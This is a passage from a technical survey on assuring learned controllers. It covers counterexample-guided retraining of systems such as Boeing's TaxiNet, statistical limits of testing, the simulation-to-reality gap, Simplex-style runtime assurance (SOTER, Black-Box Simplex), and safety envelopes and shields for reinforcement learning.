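| Counterexamples from random sampling | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| Counterexamples from evenly spread (Halton) sampling | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| Counterexamples from an active (cross-entropy) sampler | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| Counterexamples forced to differ from one another | 76.7% | 88.2% |

Counterexamples clearly beat standard augmentation. But no group received 750 new images chosen at random, whether or not the network failed on them, so some of the gain may come simply from having new images. The test is also narrow. Random sampling found only 103 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, so the test covers roughly the hardest 1% of scenes.

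The table of failures made the search more efficient. The images the network got wrong often had unusual car models or cluttered backgrounds. When Dreossi and colleagues restricted the sampler to these features, it found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, and adding 250 of them worked about as well as adding 750 random ones.

### The redesign of TaxiNet

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system for taxiing an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the plane is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. A hand-written controller then steers. Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

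In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) connected VerifAI to the flight simulator X-Plane. Their Scenic program varied the plane's starting position and angle, the time of day, the clouds and the rain. Because the plane could start up to 8 metres off the centreline, they gave it 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

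In about 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met this specification only 55% of the time, and in 9% of runs the plane left the runway. Failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them, and the harder task was explaining them. Plots of the score against each scene feature showed that TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off about 1,450 metres down the runway, where another runway crosses and the markings disappear.

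A third weakness, harder to explain, was that TaxiNet did worse on clear afternoons, when the runway was bright and easy to see, than under dark clouds. The plane's own shadow moved across the afternoon images, and when Fremont and colleagues switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. They also reran the failed runs with the true position and angle in place of the network's estimates. Every run met the specification, so the network was at fault rather than the steering.

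They then trained new networks on simulated images, keeping the training set the same size as Boeing's.

| Training images | Runs that met the specification | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes from the same program | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

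Most of the improvement came from the broad new training set, which removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. Part of it may have occurred only because the new training images came from the same program as the tests, while Boeing's images did not. Concentrating training on the known weak spots added another three points, but the plane then tracked the centreline less well on the rest of the runway.

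Fremont and colleagues also ran the comparison that the 2018 study lacked. Starting from the 82% network, they enlarged the training set by 20% and trained for longer. The success rate rose to 85% with more random scenes, stayed at 82% with scenes from a sampler that had learned where the network failed, and fell to 73% with images of the intersection alone. For TaxiNet, the failures were more useful for showing what the training set lacked than as training data. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is too high for a safety-critical system, and TaxiNet was a prototype not meant for deployment. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) uses simulated runs of this kind to train a monitor that warns when the network is likely to fail.

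### Repairing the controller itself

The same loop can retrain a controller that chooses actions. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, trained a simulated ship to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions. In every round of training, a falsifier steered a second ship to make the first one break a rule, and these encounters became training scenarios. The second ship also had to obey the rules, so that the first ship was responsible for any violation.

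Rules of this type say that *if* two ships are on a collision course, one must give way. A ship that never meets another satisfies them trivially, and an ordinary score doesn't show which part of the rule produced the result. Müller and colleagues therefore scored the "if" part separately, so that the falsifier first created an encounter and then searched for a violation.

In 10,000 random scenarios, ships trained this way followed the rules in 89% to 90% of the encounters where a rule applied, compared with 78% for a ship trained on random traffic. They also got into more such encounters, so the share of all runs with a violation fell only from 4.3% to about 3.5%. They reached their destination in about 45% of runs, compared with 75% for the ship trained on random traffic. That is a large drop relative to the improvement in following the rules, although a different balance of rewards might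 reduce it.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* describes a more general weakness of retraining. Retraining changes the policy everywhere, so fixing one failure can cause another, and nothing guarantees that the process makes progress or ends. TaxiNet's poorer tracking away from the intersection is one such side effect. The paper's own method, ReachECO, leaves the controller unchanged outside the regions it repairs, but needs a sound model of the plant, which a camera-based system lacks.

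In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), language models repair a small tractor-steering neural network by writing new weights directly into it. Without a simulator, only two of ten attempts worked, although the models named the same cause in all ten, a delay between the steering command and the movement of the wheels. With feedback from simulated runs, both tested models repaired the network and also wrote a working controller into a network whose weights were all zero. Three of the four resulting controllers completed every unseen test path, and the fourth failed on one path in 512.

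### What 1,000 runs without a failure mean

A loop with a falsifier can't produce a proof, although every failure it finds is a real failure of the simulated system. Dreossi and colleagues needed 6 hours to collect the first round of counterexamples, 14 for the second and 26 for the third, and gave up on the fourth after more than 50. They call this growing difficulty an informal measure of assurance. It can't be a formal one, because a different sampler might have found the fourth round in an hour.

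Random testing does give a number. If each run fails independently with probability p, the probability of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 runs without a failure, the bound is about 0.3%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million failure-free runs. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026), it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on real roads to show with statistical confidence that an automated car causes no more deaths than human drivers do, and a software update can mean collecting new evidence.

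The formula requires independent runs drawn from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't apply to runs that an active sampler chose or to old test scenes that the designer has since used for retraining. Even when it applies, it covers only the distribution sampled. The idle trolley has about a 59% chance of getting through 1,000 random runs without a failure, which would give a bound of 0.3%. That bound would be correct, since the true failure rate is 0.05%. But if the wind blows steadily from one side, with every gust between 0.8 and 1, practically every five-step run ends outside the safe states, even though the gusts are within the limit |d| ≤ 1. The proof for u = −0.5x covers all wind within that limit, including this case.

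A search is also limited to the features in the scenario program and the effects the simulator can render. The scenario program for TaxiNet did not include the plane's shadow, which appeared only because X-Plane computed it from the time of day and the weather. In a simulator without shadows, TaxiNet would have appeared to work well on clear afternoons.

### From the simulator to the road

According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, a simulator can miss failures that happen in reality, which creates false confidence, or produce failures that never happen in reality, so that engineers spend their time on the simulator's faults.

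Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how often simulation results held for a real self-driving car on a test track. They built a detailed digital copy of the track and simulated the car turning right while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. They used VerifAI to vary when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they stopped. They then repeated selected cases on the track with a dummy. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and in one the car hit the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. Simulation was therefore a good way to choose track tests, though it didn't guarantee safety on the track. These figures come from a single scenario and a few selected cases, so they don't give a general rate.

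Later work has not closed this gap. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) ran a small physical vehicle and its digital copy in four settings, from pure simulation to fully real driving, and identified conditions under which failures in one setting don't carry over to another. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 76% tried to reduce the gap, but only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as both sensor accuracy and safety outcomes. More realistic simulated images don't by themselves show that a car that passes in simulation would also pass on the road. Engineers from several companies said in interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) that a simulator good enough for testing planning or control may still be unsuitable for testing perception, the part of a camera-based system that most needs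 such testing.

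## When should control pass to the verified controller?

Neither simulation nor track tests can rule out a failure on the road, so a machine with an unproved controller needs something that can take over when that controller goes wrong. Zhu and colleagues' shield does this by checking each action against an invariant. In the more common arrangement, a decision module monitors the machine and switches between an advanced controller and a safe one. Even a perfect safe controller can't prevent an accident if the module switches too late, but if it switches too early, the machine spends most of its time under the slower controller and gains little from the advanced one.

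### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is Simplex. As Crenshaw (2008) recounts, Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described it in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating control software while the system was running.

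*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting routine is correct, but can't prove it for a fast one. They can still use the fast routine if they allow it only to rearrange the list, set a timer, and check that the output is in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the fast routine is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, whatever bugs the fast routine has.

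There is often no test for whether a controller's command is correct. Sha proposes checking the state that the command would lead to. If the safe controller could still recover from that state, the decision module can let the command through without knowing whether it is a good one.

The advanced controller needs no proof and can even be a person. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft in states that the secondary one can stabilise.

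Sha's 2001 paper also gives a reason for adding one simple controller rather than several complex ones that vote. Foo's slides on the paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, explain the underlying model, in which reliability falls exponentially with complexity divided by development effort. Suppose a team can write one program that works with probability 90%. If the team splits into three groups that each write a version with a third of the effort, each version works with probability 0.9³, or 73%. A majority vote among the three is then right only 82% of the time, even if their faults are independent. In this model, voting helps only if the single program would have been more than about 95% reliable. A simple controller needs much less effort to become reliable, so it takes less effort away from the main program.

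### Why "not yet touching" is the wrong safe set

Consider a car approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h). It can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and brake at 8 m/s², and its safe controller brakes as hard as it can. The safe set must exclude some states in which the car has not yet touched the obstacle, because a crash is already inevitable in them, as when the car is one metre away at 20 m/s. A decision module that checked for a collision 0.2 seconds ahead would switch to the safe controller about 4 metres from the obstacle, and the car would still hit it at about 18 m/s.

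Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule at the moment, from the safe set, which is invariant under a given controller. For the car, with distance d to the obstacle and speed v, the safe set is

d ≥ v²/16

because v²/(2 · 8) is the stopping distance. At 20 m/s this is 25 metres. Under full braking, every metre the car travels also shortens its stopping distance by a metre, so the margin d − v²/16 stays constant and the car never leaves the set. No controller limited to the same brakes could keep the car safe from a state outside it.

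The safe set is harder to calculate for plants with more variables. Foo describes how Sha's method calculates it for plants that are linear or can be divided into linear pieces. The operating limits form a flat-sided region of the state space, and a solver looks for the largest ellipsoid inside it on which a Lyapunov function decreases under the safe controller. This ellipsoid is an invariant set, so its boundary can serve as the switching line.

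### Looking two periods ahead

In practice, the decision module checks the state only at intervals, and the safe controller needs time to react. If the car switched controllers exactly at the boundary of the safe set, any delay would cause a crash. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), which presents a programming framework for robots, gives a switching rule that allows for the delay. The rule also covers the return to the advanced controller, for which Desai and colleagues found no principled method in earlier systems.

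The programmer supplies an advanced controller, a safe controller, a decision period Δ, a safe set, and a smaller "safer" set within it. Let Reach(s, \*, t) be the set of all states that the system can reach from state s within time t, where the asterisk means that the controller may issue any commands at all. The decision module runs once every Δ and applies these rules:

- If the safe controller is in charge and the state is in the safer set, control passes to the advanced controller.
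- If the advanced controller is in charge and Reach(s, \*, 2Δ) extends outside the safe set, control passes to the safe controller.
- Otherwise, nothing changes.

To see why the rule looks 2Δ ahead, suppose Δ is 0.5 seconds and the car is 54.6 metres from the obstacle when the decision module runs. The car barely passes the test, so the advanced controller keeps control and immediately accelerates as hard as possible. Half a second later, the car is going 21.5 m/s with 44.2 metres left, and the decision module orders a switch. The safe controller also runs every half second, so it may take another half second to start braking. By then the car is going 23 m/s and has 33.1 metres left, exactly the distance it needs to stop.

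In general, the car must switch at the distance

2Δ · v + ½ · 3 · (2Δ)² + (v + 3 · 2Δ)²/16

where the first two terms are the distance travelled during the delay and the last is the stopping distance afterwards. At 20 m/s this gives:

| Δ | Distance travelled in 2Δ | Speed after 2Δ | Stopping distance from that speed | Distance at which to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 4.1 m | 20.6 m/s | 26.5 m | 30.6 m |
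| 0.5 s | 21.5 m | 23 m/s | 33.1 m | 54.6 m |

With the slower decision module, the car has to brake at more than twice the bare stopping distance of 25 metres.

### The safety theorem

Desai and colleagues call a module well-formed if it meets these conditions:

- The decision module runs every Δ, and both controllers run at least that often.
- Both controllers send their commands through the same channels, so one can replace the other.
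- From any state in the safe set, the safe controller keeps the system in the safe set forever.
- From any state in the safe set, the safe controller eventually brings the system into the safer set and keeps it there for at least Δ.
- From any state in the safer set, the system stays in the safe set for at least 2Δ, whatever commands it receives.

Their theorem is that a well-formed module never leaves the safe set. To prove it, they show that a slightly stronger statement always holds. Whenever the safe controller is in charge, the state is in the safe set, and whenever the advanced controller is in charge, no commands could take the system out of the safe set within the next Δ. If this holds at the start, they must show that it still holds after each run of the decision module, which can end in four ways.

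If the safe controller stays in charge, the system remains in the safe set because the safe controller never leaves it.

Control passes from the safe controller to the advanced controller only if the state is in the safer set, so no commands can take the system out of the safe set for 2Δ. The decision module runs again after Δ. At every moment until then, the system is guaranteed to stay in the safe set for at least another Δ, as the statement requires.

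If the advanced controller stays in charge, the system has just passed the test for 2Δ, and the same reasoning applies.

If control passes from the advanced to the safe controller, the system has failed the test for 2Δ. But the statement held just before the test, so no commands can take the system out of the safe set within the next Δ. The safe controller runs at least once in that time, while the state is still in the safe set, and keeps it there from then on.

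The proof holds however the advanced controller chooses its commands, because Reach(s, \*, t) includes the effects of every possible command. The advanced controller can therefore be a black box, and a new version needs no new proof if its timing, channels and range of commands stay the same. The range matters because if the car can accelerate at 4 m/s² on a downhill road, with Δ = 0.5, it has to switch at 58 metres, and switching at 54.6 metres would be too late in the worst case.

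Allowing for every command also makes the rule cautious. The car has to brake at 54.6 metres even if the advanced controller was about to brake anyway. Desai and colleagues note that a more precise analysis could include only the commands that the two controllers would issue, but the advanced controller would then no longer be a black box.

### Handing control back

The proof never uses the condition that the safe controller eventually reaches the safer set. This condition affects only performance, because without it the advanced controller might never regain control.

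A car whose safe controller only brakes does not meet this condition. In the worst case above, the car stops exactly at the obstacle. It is still in the safe set, but any acceleration would take it out, so it stays at the obstacle and never reaches the safer set. With Δ = 0.5, the advanced controller can take over a stationary car only if the obstacle is at least 2.06 metres away, since the car could move 1.5 metres in one second of full acceleration and would need another 0.56 metres to stop. Braking leaves the margin d − v²/16 unchanged, so a car that starts braking with a margin of less than 2.06 metres never returns to its advanced controller. A safe controller that also reverses away from the obstacle solves the problem if the road behind the car is clear.

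The size of the safer set determines how soon control returns to the advanced controller. A large set lets it run for more of the time, but the system may then switch back and forth rapidly. This chatter can wear out actuators and feel abrupt to passengers. Hobbs and colleagues call a system unlatched if it returns control as soon as the reason for switching disappears, and latched if it waits for a separate release condition.

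In their drone tests, Desai and colleagues used the largest safer set that their conditions allow, which contains every state that passes the test for 2Δ. This makes the system unlatched, and the advanced controller is guaranteed control for only one period at a time. A smaller safer set would reduce switching but leave the slow controller in charge for longer. In SOTER, the programmer chooses both Δ and the safer set.

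### Combining several modules

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a surveillance drone with three modules. One checks that the planned route avoids obstacles, one keeps the drone close to the route, and one lands it before the battery runs out. Each has its own advanced controller, safe controller and decision module, so nobody has to design a single safe controller for the whole drone.

The composition theorem states that if every module is well-formed, and no two modules share components or output channels, their safety guarantees all hold when the modules are combined. This is because each module's proof already allows for any behaviour of its surroundings, and adding another module only restricts what those surroundings can do.

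Because each module's guarantee must hold in any surroundings, it also can't depend on help from the other modules. In the drone, the battery module's landing plan reaches the motors only through the route-following module, whose own safe controller may be flying the drone slowly at that moment. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that one module may need another to switch at the same time, but leave this coordination to future work. The theorem also guarantees only the individual properties, so the designer still has to show that together they make the whole drone safe.

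The battery module shows how easily the "not yet touching" mistake can slip in. Desai and colleagues define its safe set as any charge above zero. Taken literally, this breaks the condition on the safe controller, because a drone high in the air with 0.1% charge can't land safely. Their switching rule avoids the problem by keeping a reserve. The drone starts landing when

current charge − most charge that 2Δ of flight can use < charge needed to land from the maximum height

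If landing takes 10% of the battery and 2Δ of flight takes at most 3%, the drone lands when its charge drops below 13%. The advanced controller regains control only above 85%, so someone has to recharge the drone first.

### The drone tests

For the module that follows the route, the advanced controller was the standard one in PX4, an open-source autopilot. It optimised for time, and at high speed it sometimes overshot and hit obstacles. The safe controller came from FaSTrack, a tool that synthesises controllers with a guaranteed limit on how far they stray from a route. The drone took an average of 10 seconds to fly a circuit of four waypoints with the advanced controller alone, 14 seconds with SOTER's protection, and 24 seconds with the safe controller alone. SOTER preserved about 70% of the time that the advanced controller saved, a much larger share than the Aegis shield preserved.

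Desai and colleagues then simulated 104 hours of flight, covering about 1,500 kilometres between random points in a city. The advanced controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time, and the safe controllers took over 109 times to avoid a potential failure. The drone still crashed 34 times, about once every three hours.

These crashes are consistent with the theorem, because the system did not meet the theorem's timing condition. In all 34 cases the decision module ordered the switch, but the computer didn't run the safe controller in time. This happened in roughly a third of the emergencies if the 109 takeovers include the crashes, and roughly a quarter if they don't. SOTER ran on ordinary operating-system timers, which don't guarantee when a program will run. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent the crashes, but they did not test one.

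Even a short delay in switching to the safe controller can cause a crash. In the car example with Δ = 0.1, suppose the car only just passes the test and the advanced controller keeps accelerating. If the safe controller starts a tenth of a second later than the proof allows, the car hits the obstacle at almost 7 m/s. Sha's 2008 paper already listed timeliness as one of three properties that designers have to verify. The other two are that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller works correctly despite those faults.

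Some of the 109 takeovers may not have prevented a crash, because the decision module switches when some sequence of commands could take the drone out of the safe set, even if the advanced controller would not have issued those commands. Desai and colleagues report no equally long simulation without protection, so it is unclear how many crashes SOTER prevented.

The guarantee also depends on other assumptions:

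- All obstacles are stationary and known in advance, and there is no wind.
- The software that estimates the drone's position and speed is trustworthy, with errors inside known bounds.
- The model of the drone's motion is accurate, and so are the reachable sets calculated from it. Desai and colleagues used existing tools for these calculations and treat the methods as outside the scope of their paper.
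- The advanced controller issues only commands within the assumed range.

### Checking the fallback while the system runs

SOTER requires a safe controller that works from every state in the safe set. There is no direct method for building one for nonlinear plants, and many of the best controllers are too complicated to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. Its fallback controller does not have to be verified and can even be wrong, because the decision module checks each of the controller's plans before relying on that plan.

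The decision module always stores one plan, which is a finite sequence of commands. A plan is permanently safe if the system stays within its limits while executing the commands and then repeating the last one forever, whatever the disturbance. Each time step proceeds as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller adds further commands to make a complete plan that starts with the proposed one.
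3. The decision module checks whether this plan is permanently safe. If it is, the plan replaces the stored one. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the stored plan remains.
4. The system executes the first command of the stored plan and deletes it.

Suppose the car's time step is 0.5 seconds and it is 40 metres from the obstacle. The advanced controller proposes to continue at 20 m/s. The fallback controller adds full braking until the car stops, so the plan needs 35 metres, 10 for the first step and 25 for braking. The decision module accepts the plan, and after one step the car is 30 metres from the obstacle. The same proposal would again need 35 metres, so the decision module rejects it. The car then follows the stored plan and brakes, stopping 5 metres from the obstacle. SOTER with Δ = 0.5 would have switched at 54.6 metres. Black-Box Simplex can switch later because it checks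 the actual command before the car executes it.

The proof of safety is a short induction. The system starts with a permanently safe plan, and the decision module replaces it only with another permanently safe plan. After each step, the rest of the plan is still permanently safe, so the system always has a safe plan to follow. Mehmood and colleagues also prove a transparency theorem, which shows that the architecture never interferes with the advanced controller if the advanced controller's commands always leave the system able to stay safe, the fallback controller finds a permanently safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every such plan. The theorem matters because a decision module could also keep the system safe by rejecting every proposal, which would make the advanced controller useless.

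A slow check now reduces performance rather than safety, but the computer still has to send the next stored command on time.

Mehmood and colleagues first simulated robots that start on a circle and swap places with the robots opposite. Both controllers planned by solving an optimisation problem, and the team made them unreliable by stopping the solver early. With 12 robots, the decision module rejected ten plans, and every robot still reached its target. The smallest distance between any two was 1.724, just above the required 1.7. To allow for sensor errors or disturbances, the decision module can calculate reachable sets instead of simulating one run. For seven robots with 28 state variables in total, this took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop, compared with a time step of 300 milliseconds. The robots' motion is linear, which makes the calculation much easier.

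The theorem requires a correct decision module, and the robots' module seems to have a small flaw. It accepts a plan if the robots stay far enough apart while executing it and their straight-line paths afterwards never cross. But paths can come close without crossing. If one robot then drives past another that is almost stationary and one unit from its path, the plan passes this test even though the robots violate the required distance of 1.7.

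In the second case study, up to 15 simulated F-16s start on a circle and fly straight towards the other side, so without intervention they would meet in the middle. Black-Box Simplex had to keep all aircraft at least 1,500 feet (about 460 metres) apart. The fallback controller is a set of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were designed for encounters between two aircraft, so they can fail with more. For comparison, Mehmood and colleagues also let the networks intervene directly, without the decision module.

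| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks caused much larger detours. With 15, the aircraft under Black-Box Simplex flew in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

A plan counts as permanently safe here if it ends with all aircraft nearly level and the distance between every pair increasing for several seconds. This is a better test than the one for the robots, because once two aircraft flying straight at constant speed are moving apart, they keep moving apart.

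The F-16 results assume that the model is exact. The 15 aircraft have 240 state variables with nonlinear dynamics, and Mehmood and colleagues consider reachability calculations for such systems intractable at present, so the decision module simulates a single run without disturbances. The simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. A computer that simulates 15 aircraft one after another can therefore simulate only about seven seconds ahead in each two-second decision period, while crossing the circle takes almost two minutes. A real system would need faster code or parallel processors.

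### Switching less cautiously

Designers can calculate the safe set in advance, as in Sha's method, or test individual states at run time, as Mehmood and colleagues do. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the two can be combined. A designer proves a small set safe in advance, such as all states in which a vehicle is stationary, and the decision module checks at run time whether the fallback controller can reach that set. The decision module has less to calculate when the proved set is larger.

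In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) move nearly all the calculation to design time without making the safe set much smaller. Their robot must stay within 1 metre of a path on a pavement, and whether its safe controller can recover depends on how sharply the path bends. A single safe set that covers every bend would be small, so the robot would switch to the safe controller too early even on a straight path.

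One method first finds an ellipsoid of small errors in position and direction from which the safe controller always returns the robot to the path, however the path bends. It then divides the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and the robot's states into small cells. For each combination, it calculates whether every run from that cell stays within 1 metre of the path and enters the ellipsoid. During operation, the decision module estimates the curvature of the path ahead and uses only the cells that passed for the curvatures it expects.

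The system also has more than one safe controller, each a version of the same path-following rule with different speeds and lookahead distances. The advanced controller keeps control as long as at least one of them could recover from the predicted next state. If none could, the safe controller that most recently met this condition takes over. Control can then pass to another safe controller only if that one recovers faster, which prevents the system from switching back and forth between safe controllers. The advanced controller regains control once the robot is well inside the ellipsoid.

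A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than 10% of the time between commands. Jäger and colleagues report that the robot stayed within its limits when they injected faults, and that the system protected a physical robot with a learned controller.

The guarantee has two weak points. If the path goes from one range of curvature to another during a recovery, the decision module requires the robot to start in a cell that passed for both ranges. But by the time the second range applies, the robot may have left the cells that passed for that range. The other weak point is the prediction of the next state. Looking one step ahead was enough in a simulation with the same equations as the proof, but a more realistic simulator required a longer prediction, whose length Jäger and colleagues determined by experiment.

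Faster reachability calculations could allow more checking during operation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats real-time reachability as a basis for Simplex switching, if the calculation fits the available computing time. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) combines the bound propagation used to verify neural networks with methods for continuous motion, and runs the calculations in parallel. It uses the resulting reachable sets to plan motion for a simulated quadrotor and a real robot that pushes objects. These are planning tasks, so they don't show that the method meets the strict deadlines of a decision module. Jäger and colleagues still regard guaranteeing completion times on small on-board computers as a major challenge.

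Better cooperation between the controllers may also prevent unnecessary switches. In Neural Simplex, the safe controller sends the advanced one limited information for this purpose. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends cooperation to the perception system, which detects obstacles. SOTER's proof assumes that this system is reliable.

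## How can a controller keep learning without leaving the safe region?

SOTER and Black-Box Simplex keep a machine safe whatever commands the advanced controller proposes, so that controller can still be learning. This is useful because a reinforcement learning algorithm learns that an action is bad by trying it, and a real robot may not survive its first crash. Training first in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) points out that small differences between training and real conditions can disrupt a trained network. Earlier robotics experiments relied on makeshift protection, such as a pilot who could take over a helicopter, an empty test track for a car, or a net around a quadrotor.

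Safety during training and safety of the finished controller are separate requirements. A policy can end up safe after thousands of crashes in a simulator, while a learner with an override may never crash in training but still learn a policy that crashes without the override.

Ordinary training methods do badly on the first requirement. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) reports how many safety violations occurred while two algorithms learned ten simulated control tasks. One was DDPG, a standard algorithm, which received a penalty for each violation. The other was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which measures violations separately from reward and tries to keep them below a limit throughout training. Each algorithm broke the safety rules on eight of the ten tasks. On a pendulum task, DDPG averaged 92 violations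 per training run and CPO averaged 9,906.

### The safety envelope

A learner can explore freely while the plant is inside the safety envelope, the set of states from which some controller could still keep the plant safe against every disturbance in the model. At the edge of the envelope, a safe action overrides the learner's choice.

Fisac and colleagues compute the envelope with a value function. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest safety limit, with a negative sign beyond the limit. The value of x is the smallest margin the plant will ever have if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst:

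V(x) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the lowest l(x(t)) for t ≥ 0

The envelope is the set where V(x) ≥ 0. For the car approaching an obstacle, l is the distance left, and V is that distance minus the stopping distance. At 20 m/s and 30 metres from the obstacle, l is 30 but V is only 5.

A computer can find V on a grid of states by working backwards. It starts with V = l and repeatedly replaces the value of each state with

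min( l(x), max over u, min over d, of V(next x) )

until the values stop changing. Fisac and colleagues solve the continuous-time version, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. Their rule for the override is then simple. If V(x) > 0, the learner acts, and otherwise the system takes the action that raises V fastest under the worst disturbance.

The envelope depends heavily on the assumed disturbance. Suppose the trolley's motor can push with a force of at most 0.5. Against gusts of up to 1, the envelope is empty, because a steady gust eventually pushes the trolley out of [−4, 4] from any starting point. If measurements justify a bound of 0.4, the motor can overcome any gust, and the envelope is the whole of [−4, 4]. An overcautious bound can therefore leave the learner no room, but the envelope doesn't protect the learner if real gusts exceed the bound.

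Fisac and colleagues therefore estimate the bound from flight data. They subtract the model's predicted acceleration from the measured acceleration and treat the difference as a disturbance that depends on the state. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function and the uncertainty of each estimate, gives a 95% interval for the disturbance in every state. These intervals become the new bound, from which the computer recalculates V. The 95% applies to each state separately, so the probability that the bound holds along the whole edge of the envelope can be lower.

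### A quadrotor that learns in mid-air

In tests of the method, real quadrotors had to follow a vertical path between the floor and a height of 2.8 metres. In one flight, the learner started in mid-air with all its weights at zero, so it applied no thrust and the quadrotor fell. Near the floor, the override commanded full thrust. The quadrotor then hovered just above the ground while control switched between the learner and the override, until the learner managed to climb after about 40 seconds. The quadrotor never crashed, and after a minute it was roughly following the path, with the override acting only during steep descents.

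The override slowed the learning at first, because data collected while it was in control contain little information about how the learner's own commands would have worked.

In another flight, the system updated the envelope while the quadrotor was in the air. The envelope computed after ten seconds of data was too large because the Gaussian process had data from too few states. A check on whether recent measurements still fitted the bound kept the quadrotor away from the floor until the system replaced the faulty envelope with one based on 20 seconds of data. This new envelope gave the learner more room than the original, conservative one.

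In the last test, a fan started blowing at the quadrotor from near the floor. Without the check, the quadrotor hit the ground several times, even though its envelope allowed for a disturbance of 2 m/s² in either direction. With the check, it stayed out of the disturbed air.

The envelope in these flights had only two dimensions, height and vertical speed. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that both the reachability calculation and the Gaussian process scale poorly. Splitting the plant into loosely connected parts can help.

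### Shields from a safety game

If a designer can describe the plant with finitely many states, an algorithm can calculate exactly which actions to forbid. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The learner tries to save heating energy, which depends on the water level in a way nobody knows in advance.

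The method turns the safety rules and this rough model into a game with 602 states. In each turn, the environment chooses what happens to the water level and the controller chooses the valve setting. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with all states that break no rule.
2. Remove every state in which the environment can leave the controller with no action that is sure to stay in the remaining set.
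3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.

The controller can stay safe forever from any remaining state, so the shield allows exactly those actions that are certain to lead to one. Above 93 litres, for example, the shield doesn't let the learner open the valve, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres while nothing flowed out. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if the model allows a violation that no later choice could prevent.

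A shield can give the learner a list of allowed actions before each choice, or it can replace an unsafe action afterwards. Replacement also works with a finished policy that was never designed for a shield, but during training the learner needs a reward to record for the rejected action. This can be a penalty or the reward that the substitute action earned. If it is the substitute's reward, the learner has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action. Even a penalty doesn't guarantee that unsafe actions disappear from the final policy, so Alshiekh and colleagues leave the shield on after training with either reward.

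"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" tested shields on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, a water tank and the video game Seaquest. No shielded learner broke a rule, whereas the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded learners also tended to learn faster, except in Seaquest, where the shield made no difference to the score. In the grid worlds, they learned faster partly because they could submit a ranked list of actions and learn something about several of them in one step.

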